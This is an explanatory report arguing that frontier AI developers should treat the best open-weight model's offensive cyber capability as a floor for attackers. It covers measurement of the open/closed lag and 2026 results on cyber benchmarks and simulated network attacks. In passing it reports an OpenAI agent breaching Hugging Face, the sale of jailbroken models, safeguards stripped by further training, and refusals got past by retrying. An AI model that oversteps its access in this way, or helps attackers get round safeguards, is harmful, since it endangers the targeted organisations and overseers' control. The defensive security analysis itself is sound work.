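# Open-weight models as a minimum for the cyber capability that AI developers assume attackers have

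## What does it mean to treat open-weight models as a floor?

The floor assumption is a rule for planning the security of companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company that follows it plans as if every capable attacker had at least as much help as the best freely downloadable AI model can give with finding software flaws, breaking into networks and moving through them. The rule holds however tightly the company restricts its own models, because attackers can get this help elsewhere.

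A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Two examples from 2026 are GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A closed model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, stays on machines that its developer controls, and users reach it only through the developer's interfaces. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from fully closed interfaces, through releases that impose conditions on the downloader, to unrestricted downloads. "Frontier" here means the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date.

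Control over the interface matters because most protection against misuse depends on it. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or running classifiers that screen what users ask. Access controls limit who may use a model and for what, for example by vetting customers and banning accounts. The developer of a closed model can tighten both after release, and can also withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options at release.

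A threat model describes whom an organisation is defending against, what those attackers want, what they can do and what limits them. Security teams need one because no budget covers every conceivable attack. Much of the reassurance in a threat model comes from the limits on attackers. The AI security company Irregular argues in *Offense at Scale* that most threat models assume, without stating it, that expert intruders are few and that each can pursue only so many targets. It calls this condition attacker scarcity. On this account, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the experts have more valuable targets, and its own defences may contribute little to its safety. Software that does part of the experts' work makes the limits on attackers less reassuring.

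A frontier developer is one of the more valuable targets. Its most obvious asset is the weights of its models. A thief who copies them gets a frontier model without safeguards or access controls, much like a private open-weight release. Training methods are also worth stealing, because a rival who learns which data, settings and techniques worked can build a comparable model. A training method may fit in a short document, while the weights of a large model take up a great deal of storage. The developer also has to protect its internal systems, including code, passwords, customers' data and the computing clusters used for training. An intruder with access to those could tamper with a model as well as steal one. The developer's agents, which are AI models that act through tools, need protection too, because an intruder who takes over an agent gains its permissions. Agents can also cause damage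 outside the company. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it can make a large difference to what the model achieves. In APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of a harness called IronCurtain reports finding zero-days with both closed models and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, and concludes that the ability lies in the harness as well as in the model. "The help that the best open-weight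 model can give" therefore has to mean the help it gives inside a good harness.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the floor assumption runs as follows.

1. On offensive cyber tasks, the best downloadable models match the closed frontier of some months earlier.
2. Once someone has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them or enforce the model's safeguards.
3. A capable attacker can afford to run such a model and knows how to operate it.
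4. The capability counts in real attacks as well as in tests.
5. A defender cannot see what an attacker holds, and so must plan for what the attacker could hold.

Conclusion: a frontier developer's threat model should grant this help to every capable attacker, whatever restrictions the developer puts on its own models.

The opening premise concerns the lag, which is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at four to seven months. The premise covers only cyber tasks. AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

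The premise about recall has a technical part and a practical part. On the technical side, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways that people with the weights can remove safeguards, including further training that undoes the original safety training. It acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, and says the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. On the practical side, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a release makes a model available to every tier of attacker at once, and that the developer cannot admit some and exclude others. If this is right, the floor can rise but never fall, because a developer that raises it by releasing a model cannot later lower it.

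The word "capable" is important in the third premise. Anyone can download a large model, but *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* observes that running one locally takes hardware that most people lack, which restricts them to smaller and weaker models. The argument requires only that the groups that could seriously threaten a frontier developer have the money for computing power and the staff to set up the model.

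Test results alone don't establish what will happen in real attacks, though this is easy to overlook. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of what is gained by holding models back, distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time an attacker takes to switch to a new model, and the attacks that follow. Even if the lag is short, attackers may be slow to switch. Their attacks may also succeed no more often than before if the tests leave out whatever stops attackers in practice. AISI's simulated networks, for instance, contain no active defenders.

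The last premise is that a defender has little way of knowing before an attack whether the attacker has help from an open-weight model. The provider of a closed model can check its logs and see a suspicious account probing a bank, but when a model runs on a private machine, only its user has the logs. The victim may infer from the speed of an attack that the attacker had AI help, but only once the attack has begun. Developers should plan for help that attackers could have, even without knowing that they have it, because wrongly assuming they have none is the worse mistake. It may lead a developer to lose its weights, which it cannot get back, whereas planning for AI help too early only wastes some money. Taken alone, this reasoning would justify planning for anything an attacker might conceivably have. The other premises limit it to a particular level of help that is publicly available at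 a known date.

The conclusion holds "whatever restrictions" the developer imposes because none of the five premises refers to the developer's own access controls. Those restrictions may still keep attackers from capability above the floor.

### Where the idea appeared in 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a cautious version of the floor assumption in a blog post of 30 March 2026. According to the online notes *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, the NCSC advised defenders to assume that "at least some attackers already have access to capable AI tools". The floor assumption extends this to every capable attacker, because a company that does not know which of its attackers have the tools has no basis for exempting any of them.

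In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Their joint statement, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), does not mention open-weight models. Four days later, the newsletter writer Tom Uren connected the warning to those models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). Uren told policymakers to prepare for a world in which everyone runs a Mythos-class model on a desktop computer. Mythos is a line of Anthropic models with strong hacking ability. In July the security writer Joshua Saxe made a similar argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). Saxe argued that attackers already have powerful AI help because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, and that attackers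 have little reason to rely on closed models whose providers watch for them. Saxe concluded that defenders should get wide access to closed models, but developers can treat open-weight models as a floor without accepting that conclusion.

The term "floor" comes from the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo, who tested open-weight models on offensive tasks and described their capability as the floor, not the ceiling. The NCSC, Uren and Saxe were thinking of defenders in general. A frontier developer is an unusual defender because it also decides who may use some of the strongest tools an attacker could want. It may therefore be tempted to count its own restrictions as part of its defences.

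### Floor, ceiling and typical use

A floor is the least capability that a planner should assume an attacker has access to. Assuming this access does not mean predicting what any given attacker will do with it.

The ceiling is the most capability that an attacker could have. It may include a current closed model, reached through stolen or resold accounts. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces already sell AI-powered hacking services and jailbroken models (models whose safeguards someone has bypassed through prompting). The ceiling may also include a private harness better than any published one, or weights stolen from a developer. Developers sometimes estimate a ceiling for a single model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained its open-weight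 model, gpt-oss, further on hacking puzzles to make it as dangerous as they could. An exercise like that bounds what one model can contribute, but an attacker may have others. Published test scores can be lower than even the floor. AISI, for example, made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and says that its setup probably underestimates them slightly.

Estimates of typical use come from incidents and tend to be lower. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, observed in September that opportunistic attackers succeed well enough with vulnerabilities that are years old, and saw no rise in the use of zero-days. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed partly to cheap, capable open models. However, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven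 attacks*, the agency added that none of the exploited weaknesses was new. Typical use need not involve open weights at all. Uren describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A frontier developer should also be wary of such averages because the people who choose to attack it are unlikely to be typical attackers.

Having a tool is also different from being skilled with it. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* recalls the "script kiddies", hackers who ran other people's attack tools with little understanding of what the tools did. Their numbers grew as the tools spread. AI systems extend that pattern, though they all still work better for skilled users. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) illustrates how much skill can matter. Its system scored nine out of nine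 in an assisted setting, after months of design work on the harness, and zero out of nine when it worked autonomously. Even if the median attacker gets nothing from the model alone, the paper argues, state-aligned groups and organised criminals have the expertise to build a harness, and once someone publishes a good one, everybody has it. Models can also make up for some lack of skill. The hacker in Uren's case was careless enough to edit a résumé on the server used for the attacks and gave the models only vague instructions, but the models filled in much of the missing technique.

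A planner who treats open-weight models as a floor assumes that attackers have access to them, but does not change the estimate of the attackers' own skill. For example, suppose a criminal group of fifteen people, which has lived off extortion for some years, decides to steal an AI laboratory's weights and demand payment. It has two competent intruders, nobody who can write exploits, and $50,000 to spend on computing.

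A planner who goes by typical use expects well-written fraudulent emails, stolen passwords and attacks on vulnerabilities that already have fixes. The laboratory adopts a plan that many companies would consider respectable: it gives its staff hardware login keys, installs security fixes within two weeks and keeps a monitoring team in office hours, with someone on call at night.

Under the floor assumption, the planner keeps the same fifteen people but assumes they have the best downloadable model, with its refusals removed and many copies running on rented machines. The group's lack of an exploit writer is no longer much comfort. The model may be able to work out an exploit from a published fix in less than two weeks, so the laboratory cuts its two-week limit for installing fixes to days, and to hours for systems that face the internet. It uses the best model it has to search its own code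 for flaws before the group can. The monitoring team works around the clock and prepares for many attempts at once, and the laboratory moves the weights to machines that ordinary staff laptops can't reach. Alarms are still worth paying for, because the group's judgement has not improved and it may still make mistakes that set them off.

If the planner works from the ceiling instead, they assume the group has also bought access to a current frontier model through stolen accounts, holds a zero-day in the laboratory's remote-login software and may have bribed an employee. The planner therefore treats the outer defences as already lost and spends money on hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, on enforcing a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, and on vetting staff. These measures slow researchers down every day, and some take years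 to build. They are probably excessive against a gang of fifteen, but may not be against the intelligence service of a large state.

A plan built on the floor also needs revising on the day someone publishes a better open-weight model, whereas a typical-use plan changes when the incident reports change, and those arrive after the attacks.

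## How is the lag between open and closed models measured?

The lag of an open-weight model on a given test is the difference between two dates:

lag = release date of the open model − earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page that tracks 324 open models, applies this rule, and so does Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

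Suppose closed model A, released on 1 January, scores 40, B, released on 1 April, scores 50, and C, released on 1 July, scores 62. An open-weight model released on 1 August scores 48. B was the first closed model to reach that score, so the lag is the 122 days between B's release and the open model's, or about four months. If the open model had scored 51, C would have been the first to reach its score, and the lag would have been 31 days. Real lags vary sharply in the same way because closed models improve in steps, so an average over many models is more reliable than a figure for one.

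A lag in months is also different from a gap in points. In the example, C is 14 points ahead of the open model, but its score doesn't affect the four-month lag. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. This matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

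### How an index combines many tests

The formula requires a score for every model on a test that still distinguishes between them. Few single benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) meet this requirement for long. When a hard benchmark is new, nearly every model scores close to zero, and a year or two later the best models all score close to 100%. Testers also seldom run every model on every benchmark.

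The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The theory places students' abilities and questions' difficulties on the same line, and a student's chance of a right answer depends on how far their ability lies above or below the difficulty. In the index, models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

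score = σ(a × (C − B))

C is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and one unit below scores 12%. A model three units above scores 99.8%, so the benchmark is hardly useful for distinguishing it from a model four units above.

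Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. The method relies on overlap in which benchmarks the models were tested on. If models X and Y were both tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, the fit can compare X with Z even though they share no benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were tied for first.

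The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A model that was excellent at hacking and ordinary at everything else would get an ordinary score, so the general lag is only a rough guide to the cyber lag. Epoch keeps a separate index for cyber tasks, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to measure a lag of 6 to 7 months.

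### How long is the general lag?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 ECI points. The gap varied widely and sometimes closed. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

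Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew, because their methods differ slightly and the first has a wide interval.

The four-month figure also depends on a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled its benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. If this procedure could not separate the open model's 48 from B's 50 in the invented example, the open model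 would count as level with the frontier until C appeared on 1 July, and its lag on 1 August would be one month instead of four. When Epoch required the open model's own estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag for 2026 rose to six months. Lags from the formula above are comparable to this six-month figure rather than the four-month one, because the formula also allows no margin for statistical uncertainty.

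Lags calculated from Artificial Analysis's indices vary widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* considers only open models that beat all earlier open models, and finds lags at release from 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3). Raschka uses a different index from the same company and gives lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

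### The lag grows between releases

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, came out on 4 November. By Raschka's count, it was then 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score, and by 3 December it was 93 days behind. The lag grew by 29 days because no better open model came out in that time, even though neither model changed.

The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears, and then it drops. It is therefore shortest on the day an open model is released. If the next open model in the invented example arrives on 1 November, the lag climbs from 122 days to 213 before it falls, and averages about five and a half months. Epoch's four-month average for 2026 includes this growth, because Epoch calculated the lag separately for each day.

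When the lag grows, the minimum capability that open-weight models give attackers stays the same, while frontier closed models move further ahead of it.

A frontier developer may be more interested in how long an open-weight model will take to match the closed model the developer has just released. Past lags are only a guide to this. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no open model had reached 368. An average of past lags covers only the levels that open models have already reached, so it leaves out lags that haven't ended yet, some of which may turn out to be long.

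### What a lag of some months means in capability

A lag in months has to become a difference in ability before a security team can use it. Time horizons offer one way to do this. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months, a model that lags by L months has a time horizon shorter by a factor of

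2^(L/D)

Ho and colleagues found that a model's estimated capability correlates closely with the logarithm of its time horizon on a set of mostly software tasks (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). This gives some reason to expect models with similar scores on a general index to have similar time horizons.

For cyber tasks, the doubling time comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In these tasks, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

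In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can, and a seven-month lag means 2.8 times as long. If the closed model reliably handles tasks that take an expert two hours, an open-weight model four months behind would handle tasks of about 67 minutes, and one seven months behind would handle tasks of about 43 minutes.

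The same lag becomes a larger difference when progress speeds up:

| Time horizons double every | Factor for a 4-month lag | Factor for a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 months (software tasks) | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

AISI calculated the figure for software tasks using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The figure covers models up to Claude Mythos Preview; without that model, the doubling time is 4.2 months.

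The 4.7-month doubling time is probably too long for late 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after making the estimate, both did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a rapid advance since April. Both models broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results don't give a new doubling time, but they suggest that 1.8 and 2.8 are too low.

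The formula also assumes steady progress. It underestimates the difference between open and closed models when the lag spans a large jump, such as the one in April 2026, and overestimates it when the lag falls in a period of slow progress.

The gap in ECI points gives a rough check on the estimated lag in general ability. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 8-point gap of early 2026 would be 1.6 doublings, or a threefold difference in time horizon. With METR's doubling time of 4.2 months, Epoch's lenient four-month lag implies a factor of 1.9 and the stricter six-month lag a factor of 2.7, so the stricter lag fits the point gap better.

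### Sources of error

An error in an open model's score makes the estimated minimum wrong, while an error in a closed model's score or date changes only the measured lag.

Benchmark contamination makes open models look stronger than they are, so the measured lag is too short. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Epoch notes evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and suggests that open-weight developers tune more aggressively for public ones.

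A comparison of open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, mathematics, coding and reasoning, measures the size of this effect. It sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. In 2026 open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, so public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private figures may be somewhat too high, however, because some closed developers have had access to supposedly private questions. The comparison also rests on only about 110 threshold crossings.

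High scores can also be a poor guide to how useful a model is in daily work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis report that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks they selected, but they still prefer Fable for their work. They attribute this partly to the better products around Fable and partly to how easy it is to train for public benchmarks.

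Weak elicitation usually has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting the best out of a model through a good harness, well-chosen instructions and repeated attempts. If testers do less of this with open models than an attacker would, those models score too low and the measured lag is too long. AISI acknowledges a slight underestimate of this kind in its own tests of open models. An attacker can also train an open-weight model further, and tests at release cannot measure the effect of that training.

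Faulty hosting also lengthens the measured lag. Large open models need expensive hardware, so testers often run them on other companies' servers. Testers with private benchmarks have another reason to use outside hosts, because they don't want to send their questions to the model's developer. An outside host may run the model with a bug or poor settings, and the resulting loss of performance can be hard to notice. Epoch's data include runs through several outside hosts, and AISI used such hosts for its open-weight cyber tests. Cloutier and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by running each open model with the software, hardware and settings in use at its release.

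Missing benchmark results can also make the lag look larger than it is. In October 2025, Epoch warned that this was probably happening, because promising open models such as gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough results for a score.

It is harder to tell whether token budgets make the lag look too long or too short. These budgets cap how many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, a model may use on a task. AISI allowed 2.5 million per task in its time-horizon tests so that results from different years would be comparable, and says that this understates what models can do. In its simulated networks it allowed up to 100 million and found that performance was probably still rising at that limit, especially for recent models. A low cap may therefore hide part of the frontier's lead and make the lag look too short, though not necessarily in every comparison. When AISI raised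 the cap on its narrow cyber tasks to 50 million, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. Token caps also ignore price. Tokens from open models tend to be cheaper, so an attacker with a fixed amount of money can buy more attempts with them than an equal token budget allows.

Safeguards can distort the measured lag, mainly on cyber tests, because models seldom refuse mathematics problems. A refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have completed the task. The lag therefore comes out too short if testers use a closed model through its public interface with the safeguards on, and too long if the open model refuses tasks. AISI tested the two GPT-6 models with their cyber safeguards disabled. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks in AISI's tests, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. The score without refusals is the right one for planning, because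 attackers can remove an open model's safeguards.

Finally, public comparisons leave out models that closed developers have not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer than the lag behind the best released one. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Claude Fable 5, they assume a delay of 114 days, counted from the end of Mythos's training. If Claude Fable 5.1 also spent 114 days finished but unreleased, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 178 days behind it at release instead of 64. A developer knows when its own models finished training and can correct for the delay, but it has to guess the delay for competitors' models.

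## How far behind are open-weight models on cyber tasks?

On most tests of hacking ability in 2026, the best open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was shorter on self-contained tasks than on attacks across a network. Closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so an open model could be only a few months behind and still score far below the best closed models.

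### Short tasks and whole networks

In July, AISI compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. It first tested them on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

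GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February, a lag of four months. The three models performed similarly at all four levels, although the top level has only eight tasks, with 40 attempts per model. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

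AISI then used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps completed.

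On this range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the closed frontier on cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag was therefore at least seven months on this range, compared with five on the narrow tasks.

AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. Step counts also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it fails to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to an attacker because a good harness or a human supervisor can more easily keep a model to its plan than supply a missing skill.

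AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the February frontier, before that jump.

### Building exploits from known flaws

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that does similar work to AISI's, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again makes the lag four months. CAISI combined the results of several benchmarks using item response theory, which Epoch's index resembles. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it ten times out of eleven.

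The two agencies used different tasks and ran the model in different ways. AISI relied on outside hosts, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two other benchmarks. Both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which makes a four-month lag on such tasks fairly credible. However, CAISI's main cyber benchmarks are public, so a developer can train its model for them. On a private software-engineering benchmark, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6.

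One of the cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench, shows how far the frontier had moved since February. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In CAISI's version, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and it must build the most powerful exploit it can. Because the model doesn't have to find the flaw, its position is close to that of an attacker who studies a published security fix.

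The benchmark awards up to 16 points per vulnerability for progress towards full control of the program. A model earns the first points by reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. It earns more by gaining the ability to read and change the program's memory at will, and then by taking control of what the program does next. The last points are for arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run any code the attacker chooses. A model's score is the percentage of all available points it earns. Arbitrary code execution still leaves the attacker inside the browser's sandbox, a barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, so a real attack would usually need another exploit.

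GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, or about 3.4 out of 16 points per vulnerability. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, or about 9.2 points per vulnerability. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. These gaps are compatible with a four-month lag because Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 equals, came out two months before Mythos Preview.

The gap was smaller on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard "capture the flag" problems in which a model has to break a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3, Mythos Preview 65.6 and GPT-5.5 70.5. Mythos Preview's score was 1.7 times GLM-5.2's, compared with 2.7 times on ExploitBench.

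The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later released the model's weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in a preliminary joint assessment by CAISI and AISI (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this comparison but 21.4% in the earlier one, so a difference of two or three points may come from the test setup. The best closed models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

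Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20. A score of 32% can therefore consist entirely of unfinished exploits. These may save time for someone who knows how to finish them, but they don't give an unskilled attacker control of the target.

Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's successful run counts as 32 steps, its other nine averaged about 15. Ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The one success does show that the model can complete the attack, and the agencies concluded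 that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. Its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error.

### Time horizons and the Cyber ECI

Lyptus Research measured the lag using 291 offensive tasks, with estimates of how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the expert time for tasks on which it succeeds half the time. The best closed models tested, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had time horizons of a little over three hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the work, puts the closed frontier 5.7 months ahead of GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2. Time horizons had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 should have half the time horizon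 of the best closed models, or about 1.6 hours.

The token budget made a larger difference than this. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens to retry each task it had failed, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4. Part of the rise may be luck, because a second try at failed tasks can only improve the result. But if open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker can make up for an older model by letting it work longer.

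Epoch AI's Cyber ECI combines results from many cyber benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the first version used a modified form of the method behind Epoch's general index and about fifteen benchmarks, including ExploitBench, AISI's narrow tasks and cyber ranges, several sets of capture-the-flag problems, and a test involving flawed financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Only one benchmark concerned defence.

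Before combining the scores, Epoch corrected for tasks that no model could solve. For example, the ExploitGym benchmark contains 898 vulnerabilities, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow arbitrary code execution. Epoch therefore treats 65%, or about 584 vulnerabilities, as full marks, so a model that exploits 292 gets 50%. Without this correction, the method would count impossible tasks as very hard ones.

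In October, the top open-weight model on the Cyber ECI was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart give these scores:

| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scores between the March and April frontiers, so Barry put the lag in October at six to seven months. Some scores are based on only a few tests, so models a point or two apart may be ranked in the wrong order.

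Differences of a few points can still represent months of progress. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead, yet the two models are only three points apart in the October figures. AISI had wondered whether open models could repeat the jump, and GLM-5.3, five points below Mythos Preview, had covered only part of it.

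### How capable is GLM-5.3?

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it on practice cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), but Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4, more than double that of GLM-5.2.

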